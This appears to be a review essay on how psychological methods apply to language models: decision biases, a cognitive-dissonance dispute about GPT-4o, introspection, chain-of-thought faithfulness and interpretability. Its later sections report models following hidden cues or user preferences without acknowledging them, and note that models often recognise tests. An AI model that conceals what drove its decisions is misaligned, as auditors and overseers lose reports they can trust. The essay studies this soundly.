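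The theory also attributes people's sensitivity to context partly to their limited attention. If models had the same limitation, more capable ones should be less sensitive, but size and reasoning had no consistent effect. The two largest Qwen 3 models reacted less to the cues than the two smaller ones, while Gemma 3 27B reacted about three times as strongly as Gemma 3 4B. Reasoning before answering made none of the four Qwen models less sensitive and made two of them more sensitive. With reasoning on, all four showed the human pattern for both price and quality under one pair of cues, but those cues are almost instructions about what to concentrate on.

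### Higher scores and different errors

The shopping study found similar choices based on different weights. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the choices themselves differed, though mostly in details that a total score leaves out. They gave three standard psychological tasks to five models from 2024 and early 2025 and to 360 people in China, mostly around 19 years old, with 120 people doing each task.

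In the Cambridge Gambling Task, ten boxes are red or blue and one hides a coin. The player sees how many boxes there are of each colour, guesses the colour of the box with the coin, and bets between 5% and 95% of their current score. All the models almost always guessed the more common colour, which people did less reliably. They differed most in their bets. People bet around 25% when the split was 6 to 4 and much more when the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whatever the odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bet more than 60%, and GPT-4o generally bet less than half. Gemini 1.5 Pro bet least, though it bet noticeably more when the odds were very good.

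Li and colleagues call the models near-optimal because always betting the maximum on the more common colour gives the highest average score. But a player who loses a 95% bet has only a twentieth of the score left. To make the score grow as fast as possible over many rounds, a player should bet a share of it equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, a standard rule called the Kelly criterion. That share is 20% for a 6-to-4 split and 80% for 9 to 1. People's bets followed this rule more closely than those of o4-mini or DeepSeek-R1, so which players were near-optimal depends on what they were trying to achieve.

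Li and colleagues point out that failing to adjust bets to the odds is common in addiction and depression, so a person who bets this way may have a psychiatric problem. The same pattern in o4-mini wouldn't justify a diagnosis, because its link to illness comes from studies of people, in whom only certain processes are likely to produce it.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number and has to work out the rule from feedback. The rule changes without warning after eight correct matches in a row. Four of the models made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many. Those four models' mistakes came mostly from still applying the old rule. People made more mistakes unrelated to any earlier rule.

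This difference may come partly from the information each group had, not only from how they reason. Every prompt listed the model's past choices and their results, while people had to remember theirs, so some of people's stray errors may just be forgetting. The betting result is more convincing because both groups could see the odds in every round.

The third task, the Iowa Gambling Task, has four decks of cards, two of which lose money in the long run because of large penalties. All five models did better than people. By the last ten rounds, both people and models mostly chose the two good decks, which paid equally well on average. People chose these two about equally often, while three of the models preferred the deck with rarer penalties and two preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties. Li and colleagues also fitted a formula with terms for learning speed, loss aversion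 and other traits, and most of the values were higher for the models than for people. These values need careful reading, because a formula with a term for loss aversion will return a value for it from any series of choices, whatever process produced them.

How closely a model resembles people can also depend on the kind of question. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put sixteen questions from the psychology literature to twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier. Six questions were about preferences. One came from Kahneman and Tversky, who told people that they had been given $1,000 and offered them either another $500 or an even chance of another $1,000. Most took the $500. In a second version, people were told that they had been given $2,000 and had to choose between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most now gambled, although the final amounts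 were the same in both versions. The other ten were about beliefs, such as how much a small sample can show, and had answers that follow from probability theory.

Bini and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times and sorted the answers into rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are), and other. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave the human-like answer to five of the six preference questions and the rational answer to all ten belief questions. The corresponding counts were four and eight for Claude 3 Opus, three and eight for GPT-4, and three and five for Llama 3 70B. Larger and newer models tended to be more human-like about preferences and more rational about beliefs. The older Claude 2, for example, gave the human-like answer to only one preference question, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro gave the rational answer to only two belief questions.

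People typically make both kinds of mistake, so models that decided as people do should have made both too. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power help them find correct answers. This is plausible, but many of the questions are famous, so a model could also have learned either the usual human answer or the correct one from textbooks. Briefly instructing the models to act as a rational investor who maximises expected utility made their answers to both kinds of question somewhat more rational, so neither pattern was completely fixed.

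### The dispute over cognitive dissonance

When people act against their views, they often change those views to fit what they did. For example, someone who opposes a health policy but agrees to write an essay in favour of it tends to like the policy better afterwards. Psychologists mostly explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of being inconsistent. The effect is much weaker, or absent, if the person was ordered to write the essay, because the order then explains why they wrote it.

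Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o. In the first experiment, they had it write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and, as a control, 50 about the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge to rate Putin on four seven-point questions. They combined the answers into a score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This score averaged 1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after a hostile one. Measured in standard deviations within the groups, writing the favourable essay raised the rating by 2.2 and writing the hostile one lowered it by 1.8. These effects are far larger than those usually found in people, perhaps partly because a model's answers vary so little.

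The second experiment had 900 sessions, 150 in each of six conditions. In half of them, the prompt told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, it said that GPT-4o could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful, a form of words that researchers also use with people. The average ratings were:

| Essay | Told what to write | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
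| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 (3.2 within-group standard deviations) when GPT-4o had no choice and 2.32 (4.2 standard deviations) when it had one. Lehr and colleagues had expected the offer of a choice to make no difference.

They reasoned that text already in the context can pull later answers in the same direction, which might fully explain the first experiment's result. But they thought this pull would be the same whether or not the model had a choice. Since having a choice increased the shift, they concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self. To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when offered a choice, they had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. The result hardly changed when they controlled for these ratings.

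About three-quarters of the gap appeared even when there was no choice, which is unusual in people. Lehr and colleagues accept that ordinary effects of context may account for that part, so the disagreement is mainly about the rest.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the offer of a choice is itself text in the context. Small changes in a prompt can have large and surprising effects, and no one takes most of these as signs of a self. This is a strong objection, because the two prompts differed in more than whether they offered a choice. For instance, only one of them mentioned which essay would be more useful. Cummins and colleagues also say that every effect in a language model is an effect of its context. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this text has this effect, just as saying that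 every change of opinion happens in the brain doesn't explain why a person changed their mind.

They also repeated the first experiment three times, varying whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it. The ratings moved toward the essay's position in every condition, even when the entire exchange arrived as a single message. GPT-4o therefore does not have to write an essay for the essay to shift its ratings. But these experiments did not vary whether the model had a choice, so we can't learn from them why the choice mattered in the second experiment.

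In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues write that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and had said that the results do not indicate sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence. New data on who wrote the essay would be relevant to whether writing it has an effect beyond that of reading it, but would not show that a self is responsible for the effect of choice.

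The experiments support some of the claims in this dispute much better than others:

- *GPT-4o's ratings of Putin follow the essay in its context.* Both teams found this, and neither disputes it.
- *The shift depends on GPT-4o having written the essay.* The experiments by Cummins and colleagues count against this, although writing the essay might still make the shift larger.
- *The prompt that offers a choice produces a larger shift.* The second experiment by Lehr and colleagues supports this for one model, one politician and one pair of prompts.
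- *The choice matters because GPT-4o has something like a self.* None of these results tests this against other explanations.

Even if a self produces this pattern in people, the last claim doesn't follow, because equifinality means that a process involving nothing like a self could produce the same pattern in GPT-4o. GPT-4o has learned from a great deal of text in which people freely take a position and then defend it, and it might continue a conversation in the same way without any representation of itself. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that a different assistant had freely chosen to write the essay. If the ratings shifted just as much, the effect would not depend on the model's own choice.

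### Crediting a model with too much or too little

Researchers have both overestimated and underestimated the minds of animals. Cherep and colleagues recount how Romanes, in the nineteenth century, tried to understand animals by imagining what he would do in their place. Morgan responded with a rule, known as Morgan's canon, against assuming higher faculties without need. Loeb then went further and described animals as little more than automatons driven by stimuli. Much later, the primatologist Frans de Waal warned that failing to find an ability does not show that it is absent. Whether an animal passes often depends on how researchers designed the test.

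Both worries apply to language models. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) introduced the work on GPT-4o by saying that AI can apparently rival humans at being irrational, a broad conclusion to draw from one model's opinions of one politician. In contrast, Hussain, Mata and Wulff's *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* criticises people who dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors without saying which abilities the models are supposed to lack. De Waal's warning also applies to the faux pas test, where GPT-4 seemed unable to infer what a character knew until the researchers changed the question. Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT models may be able to make such inferences but not do so spontaneously.

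Morgan's canon is harder to apply to a language model than to a dog. Animal psychologists can roughly rank faculties, with reflexes below habits and habits below reasoning, but nobody has a similar ranking for language models. For example, it isn't obvious whether sorting a purchase into a category is a lower faculty than guessing what the buyer is like. "It only predicts the next token" can't compete as the lowest explanation, because it fits every possible output, including the human pattern in the shopping study and its opposite.

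A researcher can respect both the canon and de Waal's warning by naming the behaviour the test measured, as Lin does with "response-organization tendency". Such labels also help avoid the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Lin gives research on "LLM selfhood" as an example.

A researcher might replace "selfhood" with "self-referential response consistency", meaning that what a model says about its own views agrees with what it said or did earlier. An experiment could refute the claim that a model is consistent in this way, and the claim can be true whether or not anything like a human self produces the answers. If later experiments show that the model represents its own choices and uses them to form its answers, the researcher can add that claim without retracting the first.

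Even the cautious label "self-referential" is not yet justified for this result, because essays supplied by the user also shifted GPT-4o's ratings. "Essay-consistent rating" would be accurate until someone shows that the shift is larger when the model wrote the essay, or chose to write it, than when someone else wrote it.

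## Do a model's stated reasons or its internal workings show how it decided?

A loan officer's decisions alone may not show how she weighs debt against income, but an observer can also ask her. Social psychologists have long asked the people in their experiments such questions, and in 1977 two psychologists argued that the answers were often wrong.

### What people know about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a test they presented to 52 passers-by as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

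Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice often work out what would plausibly cause it and report that, rather than consulting any memory of how they chose. In another of their experiments, which supports this more directly, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students got a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the reported emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't seen it predicted almost the same effect, so the accounts of those who had read it were no better than guesses.

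Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The stocking question is also unusually hard, because the effect shows up only in the choices of many people, and a shopper who picked the right-hand pair can't know whether she would have picked it on the left. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper who says she compared the pairs and the last one felt smoothest may be describing her process correctly, even if she doesn't know why it felt smoothest.

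The article became one of the most cited in consciousness studies, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) noted in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no research programme was continuing its experiments. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reported a much more careful test in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes, or two films, that differed in nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

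About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded. Other people tried to name a participant's weights after seeing all of that participant's choices, and were paid for accuracy. Participants' own reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the weights as these estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films. So people seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't infer from the choices themselves. Participants were less good at saying which of three mental shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% got all three right, compared with about 17% by chance.

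The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that anyone would accept as reasons, and told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that hardly anyone would think of as a reason. A loan officer may therefore report accurately how much she cares about debt, but not whether a file's being last in the pile affected her decision.

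### Can models report their own weights?

*Worth the Weight* describes a similar test in which 436 people and several language models chose among homes that varied on six attributes. The attribute weights GPT-4o reported matched its choices less well than people's reported weights matched theirs. Three newer models, ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did as well as people or better.

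A model could do well on this test without any self-knowledge. If it chooses homes roughly as most people do, a description of what most people care about will also fit the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment that ruled this out. The experimenters fine-tuned two models to make choices according to randomly generated weights, which common sense could not have supplied. In a separate session, the weights the models reported correlated with the ones they used at 0.54 and 0.50. For the same models without the fine-tuning, the correlations with those weights were 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the fine-tuned models' correlations to about 0.75 and improved their reports on weights that the experimenters had not trained into them.

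These reports are accurate enough to be useful, but they may not come from observing the decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the model's preferences as well as the preferences themselves. Someone who has often heard that she is a cautious lender can say so without noticing how she judges a file. An auditor who only wants to know how the model weighs each factor can use the reports either way. Their source matters more when a file is unusual, because a stored fact about the model's general habits may not apply.

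### Testing the reasoning text

Most research on models' explanations concerns the chain of thought. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret a model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did so.

The chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual test:

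1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to another option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to D.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

This resembles the stocking experiment, except that the cue is the professor instead of the position on the table. Here the experimenter has the advantage of knowing how the same model answered without the cue.

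Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They found that models followed cues such as suggested answers but never mentioned them in their explanations, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). Those models lacked the long reasoning training of later ones. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models that had it. When a cue changed an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting cues, they used the cues more but mentioned them under 2% of the time.

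Young gave the same six kinds of cue to 12 models with public weights, in 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the cue's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models about influences. The percentages are also uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

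The test also needs a cue that influences the model's answer. If a model ignores the professor, the experimenter learns that it resists this cue, but not whether it would have admitted to following it. According to the LessWrong post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used such cues much less than earlier models, which made the tests less informative, though the post's title suggests that they still mostly work.

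Real agents get much of their information from tools, not from the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the location of a cue about the user's preferences affects how faithfully a model's reasoning reflects the cue's influence. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals the user's politics. The researchers put identical text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The text either summarised the preference or consisted of raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the cue.

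If a share F of answers follow the cue, and the reasoning records the decision in a share V of those, the share that follow it without a record is

U = F(1 − V).

With F = 0.5 and V = 0.4, for example, 30% of all answers adopt the user's preference without saying so. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. U was higher for tool results than for cues in the user's message in every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because U rose for cues in the user's message, which is no improvement. A loan agent that fetches applicants' files gets nearly all its information through tools, so tests that put the cue in the user's message probably make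 its reasoning look more complete than it is.

Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna look for answers that had adopted a preference. Given one answer that had and one that had not, it would score the first higher about 72% of the time. Letting it read the model's reasoning as well as the final answer raised this by at most two percentage points, so for this purpose the reasoning added very little to what the answer already showed.

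### Leaving something out and making something up

Zaman and Srivastava think the cue test treats incomplete explanations as false ones. A model's computation has many parts running at once, and a short text has to leave most of them out. In their tests of three small models, the standard method classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. When they asked each question 16 times with the professor's opinion as the cue, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once for about 90% of questions, and the other two models did so for less than 50%. For cues in metadata or visual markings, more attempts hardly increased the chance that a model would mention the cue.

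A chance of about 13% of mentioning the professor on each attempt would be enough to produce at least one mention in sixteen attempts roughly 90% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). At that rate, a bank that read one explanation per file would miss the cue in most cases. The result does show that the models could mention the professor, so they are better described as omitting the cue than as being unable to report it.

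Other tests check whether the answer depends on the text. In one, researchers replace the whole chain of thought with three dots and check whether the answer changes. In another, they train the model to unlearn a single reasoning step. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the supposedly unfaithful texts that researchers could check this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it. But these tests measure different things, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one may not improve its results on another.

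Zaman and Srivastava also found that a cue can affect a model's answer partly through reasoning that never mentions the cue. They take this as evidence that the reasoning is more than a story made up afterwards. That seems right, but a reader still can't learn about the cue from that reasoning. Suppose an applicant's name leads a model to write at length about a thin credit history, and the model then declines the loan because of what it has written. Deleting that passage would change the decision, but a reader would not learn from it that the name played a part. Karvonen and Marks may have seen something like this when models' hiring decisions varied with race and gender but the models' reasoning mentioned neither.

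### When the model needs its reasoning

There is more reason to trust a model's reasoning text on hard tasks. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered models' reasoning partway through and let them continue. On easy questions, the models still gave the right answer. On hard ones, their answers followed the altered text even when it was wrong. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation the researchers could explain, and the type of alteration for 0.8%.

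*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two earlier studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. For example, a model that can't finish a long calculation in one step has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as people use paper for long multiplication. Following a professor's hint requires no working, so cue tests mostly examine the kind of influence a model least needs to write down.

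Even on hard tasks, the evidence concerns how the text affects the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* leaves open whether the text reflects the computation that produced it. Routine loan files are probably closer to the easy questions. Given a clean record and a small loan, a model can reach its decision immediately, and whatever it writes next may make no difference. Its reasoning about a complicated set of accounts deserves more attention.

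*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when the same model gave opposite answers to a question under two conditions, its two reasoning texts were almost as similar as texts that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. These results may be weaker evidence against stated reasons than they look, because overall similarity is a crude measure. Two texts about the same question will share most of their facts, and a single different sentence can reverse a conclusion.

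### How people's and models' reports compare

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report an influence correctly when it was conspicuous and seemed a plausible cause. Models partly fit this pattern because they report following a preference more often when someone has stated it outright. People and models can both give a sensible reason that omits what determined their choice, such as the position of the stockings or the professor's opinion.

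Other failures look less human. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A person hiding an embarrassing influence would be more likely to admit the helpful hints and conceal the harmful ones. Training may have taught the model to comment on harmful material wherever it appears, in which case acknowledging harmful hints would be a by-product of that training.

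A loan officer usually explains a decision from memory after making it, whereas a model's chain of thought comes before its answer and can help cause the decision. If someone asks for reasons later in a new session, the model can only reassess the loan file and list what would affect its decision.

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that proving people could never report their mental processes accurately would require measures such as interrupting a process at the moment it occurs. They could not do this with people, but experimenters can easily do it with a model. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, checked after every reasoning step how probable each answer had become. The models typically moved from changing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step, well before the text ended. The remaining steps did not change the answer's probability.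 Stopping once the answer was stable shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Predicting, giving a reason and explaining

Some researchers also use language models to explain other people's decisions. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that they have been giving models credit for three different achievements as if they were one. Here they are for a model that reads a loan officer's files:

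| Achievement | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the choice | "She will decline this file." | Accuracy on new files |
| Offering a rationale | "She declined because the debts looked heavy." | Readers find the account clear and plausible |
| Explaining the choice | "Debt relative to income made her decline." | Tests that connect this cause to her decisions and rule out weaker accounts |

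Wang argues that a system can predict decisions accurately and give persuasive reasons for them without being right about why they were made. One program could predict the loan officer's verdicts from the applicants' districts, and another could write a convincing paragraph attributing them to debt. The pair would still be wrong about why she declines loans. Most published evidence consists of accurate predictions and plausible reasons, which such a pair could also produce, so it doesn't show that a model has explained anything.

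Wang says that for an explanation to earn the stronger credit, researchers should state exactly what it is about, show that weaker accounts fail where it succeeds, choose evidence suited to that target, and limit the conclusion to the people and tasks they tested. If a model's explanation is that someone turned down a gamble because of loss aversion, for example, researchers could describe the same gamble as a gain and then as a loss, because general dislike of risk and loss aversion predict different choices in suitably chosen pairs of gambles.

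One objection is that people invent reasons too. They will even give convincing reasons for a choice after an experimenter has secretly changed its outcome. Wang replies that this is why psychologists treat what people say as data that needs checking, and that what models say should be checked in the same way. The reply is persuasive as a rule for research, though what explanation a rejected applicant is owed is a separate question.

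Wang writes about explanations of human decisions, but the distinction also applies when a model explains its own. An auditor can easily test it by telling a second model that the verdict on a file was "approve" and asking for the reasons, then telling it in another session that the verdict was "decline". If both sets of reasons read as well as the first model's own, plausibility is no evidence of how the first model decided. When a model explains a person's decision, even a truthful report of what led it to predict that the officer would decline may not give the officer's own reasons.

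### What opening the box adds

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers with access to the weights can change some of these numbers while the model is running and see how the output is affected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's research, in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and answered "Austin". The model might have looked up "Texas" along the way or learned to go straight from Dallas to Austin, and either would give the same answer.

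The researchers traced which internal patterns contributed to the answer and found one associated with Texas. When they replaced it with a pattern associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas pattern had played no part, the answer should have stayed the same. This is an ordinary behavioural experiment, except that the manipulation happens inside the model.

Internal evidence can also contradict what a model writes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a probe, a simple program that learns to predict the model's final answer from its activations. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probe could often identify DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start, while the model was still writing out its deliberation. By one measure, the probe's lead over a reader of the text was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on a much harder science test. On easy questions, then, the model wrote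 as if it were still working towards an answer that it had already largely settled on.

The researchers reached much the same result without looking inside the model, by cutting its reasoning short and making it answer immediately. That agreement is reassuring because each method has weaknesses. A probe can find information the model isn't using. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, probes could detect how much a model depended on its written reasoning, but pushing the activations in the directions the probes found did not reliably change that dependence.

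Looking inside a model can suggest causes that nobody had thought to test. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders turn a model's activations into short English descriptions. One copy of the model writes the description, another tries to reconstruct the activations from it, and training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close. For early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt implied this. Researchers followed this clue to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the responses had not. Someone who saw only the outputs could have spent a long time changing prompts before suspecting the training data.

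Šekrst and Geld warn against reading these descriptions as the model's thoughts. A description can contain enough information to reconstruct a state while being wrong about what the state does. In one experiment, researchers edited a description to say that the model would be penalised, rather than rewarded, for even numbers. When they converted the change back into activations, the model's choices changed too. Anthropic's researchers took this as evidence of a belief. The state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The same change would affect any of these in the same way, so equifinality is also a problem when studying a model's internal workings.

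Internal methods may also help show whether a model's accurate self-reports come from its decision process. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to choose on behalf of fictitious characters with hidden preferences. Some models learned to report those preferences accurately without any training in reporting them. The parts of the network that contributed to the choice and the parts that contributed to the report overlapped more in these models. Behaviour alone could show that the reports were accurate, but it could not reveal this overlap. So far the result applies only to a small, controlled setting.

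### The limits of looking inside

Current methods show only part of what happens inside a model. Each of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describes the activations in a single layer, and its descriptions preserve about 60% to 80% of the variation in them. To trace the Dallas answer, researchers had to train a second, more readable model to imitate the original, and the patterns they manipulated came from this imitation. When they manipulated those patterns in the original, it answered "Sacramento", so the imitation was probably not badly wrong on this point. But tracing a single prompt this way takes a lot of human work.

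For a closed model, outsiders have to hope that findings from models with public weights carry over, or rely on what the company publishes.

Turning such findings into a general account of behaviour is harder still. The Dallas experiment explains one answer to one question, but a bank wants to know how its model treats debt across thousands of files with different incomes, wordings and histories. Even if researchers found a pattern inside the model that represented debt, they would have to change it while the model processed many files and record the decisions before they could state a rule, which would amount to a large behavioural study.

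Holtzman and Tan (2025) go further in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, arguing that researchers have undervalued behavioural experiments. They point out that prompting revealed abilities nobody had predicted, while work on models' internals had largely confirmed ideas researchers already had. The faulty translations are a counterexample, though a recent one. Holtzman and Tan also say that models are easier to study than people because observation doesn't affect them. That claim is hard to defend now that models often recognise tests. They do regard the two approaches as complementary, and an audit of names could combine them. Once the audit has established that a name changes the verdict, a researcher with access to the weights could suppress the model's internal representations of race, age and social class one at a time to see which one removes the difference in verdicts.
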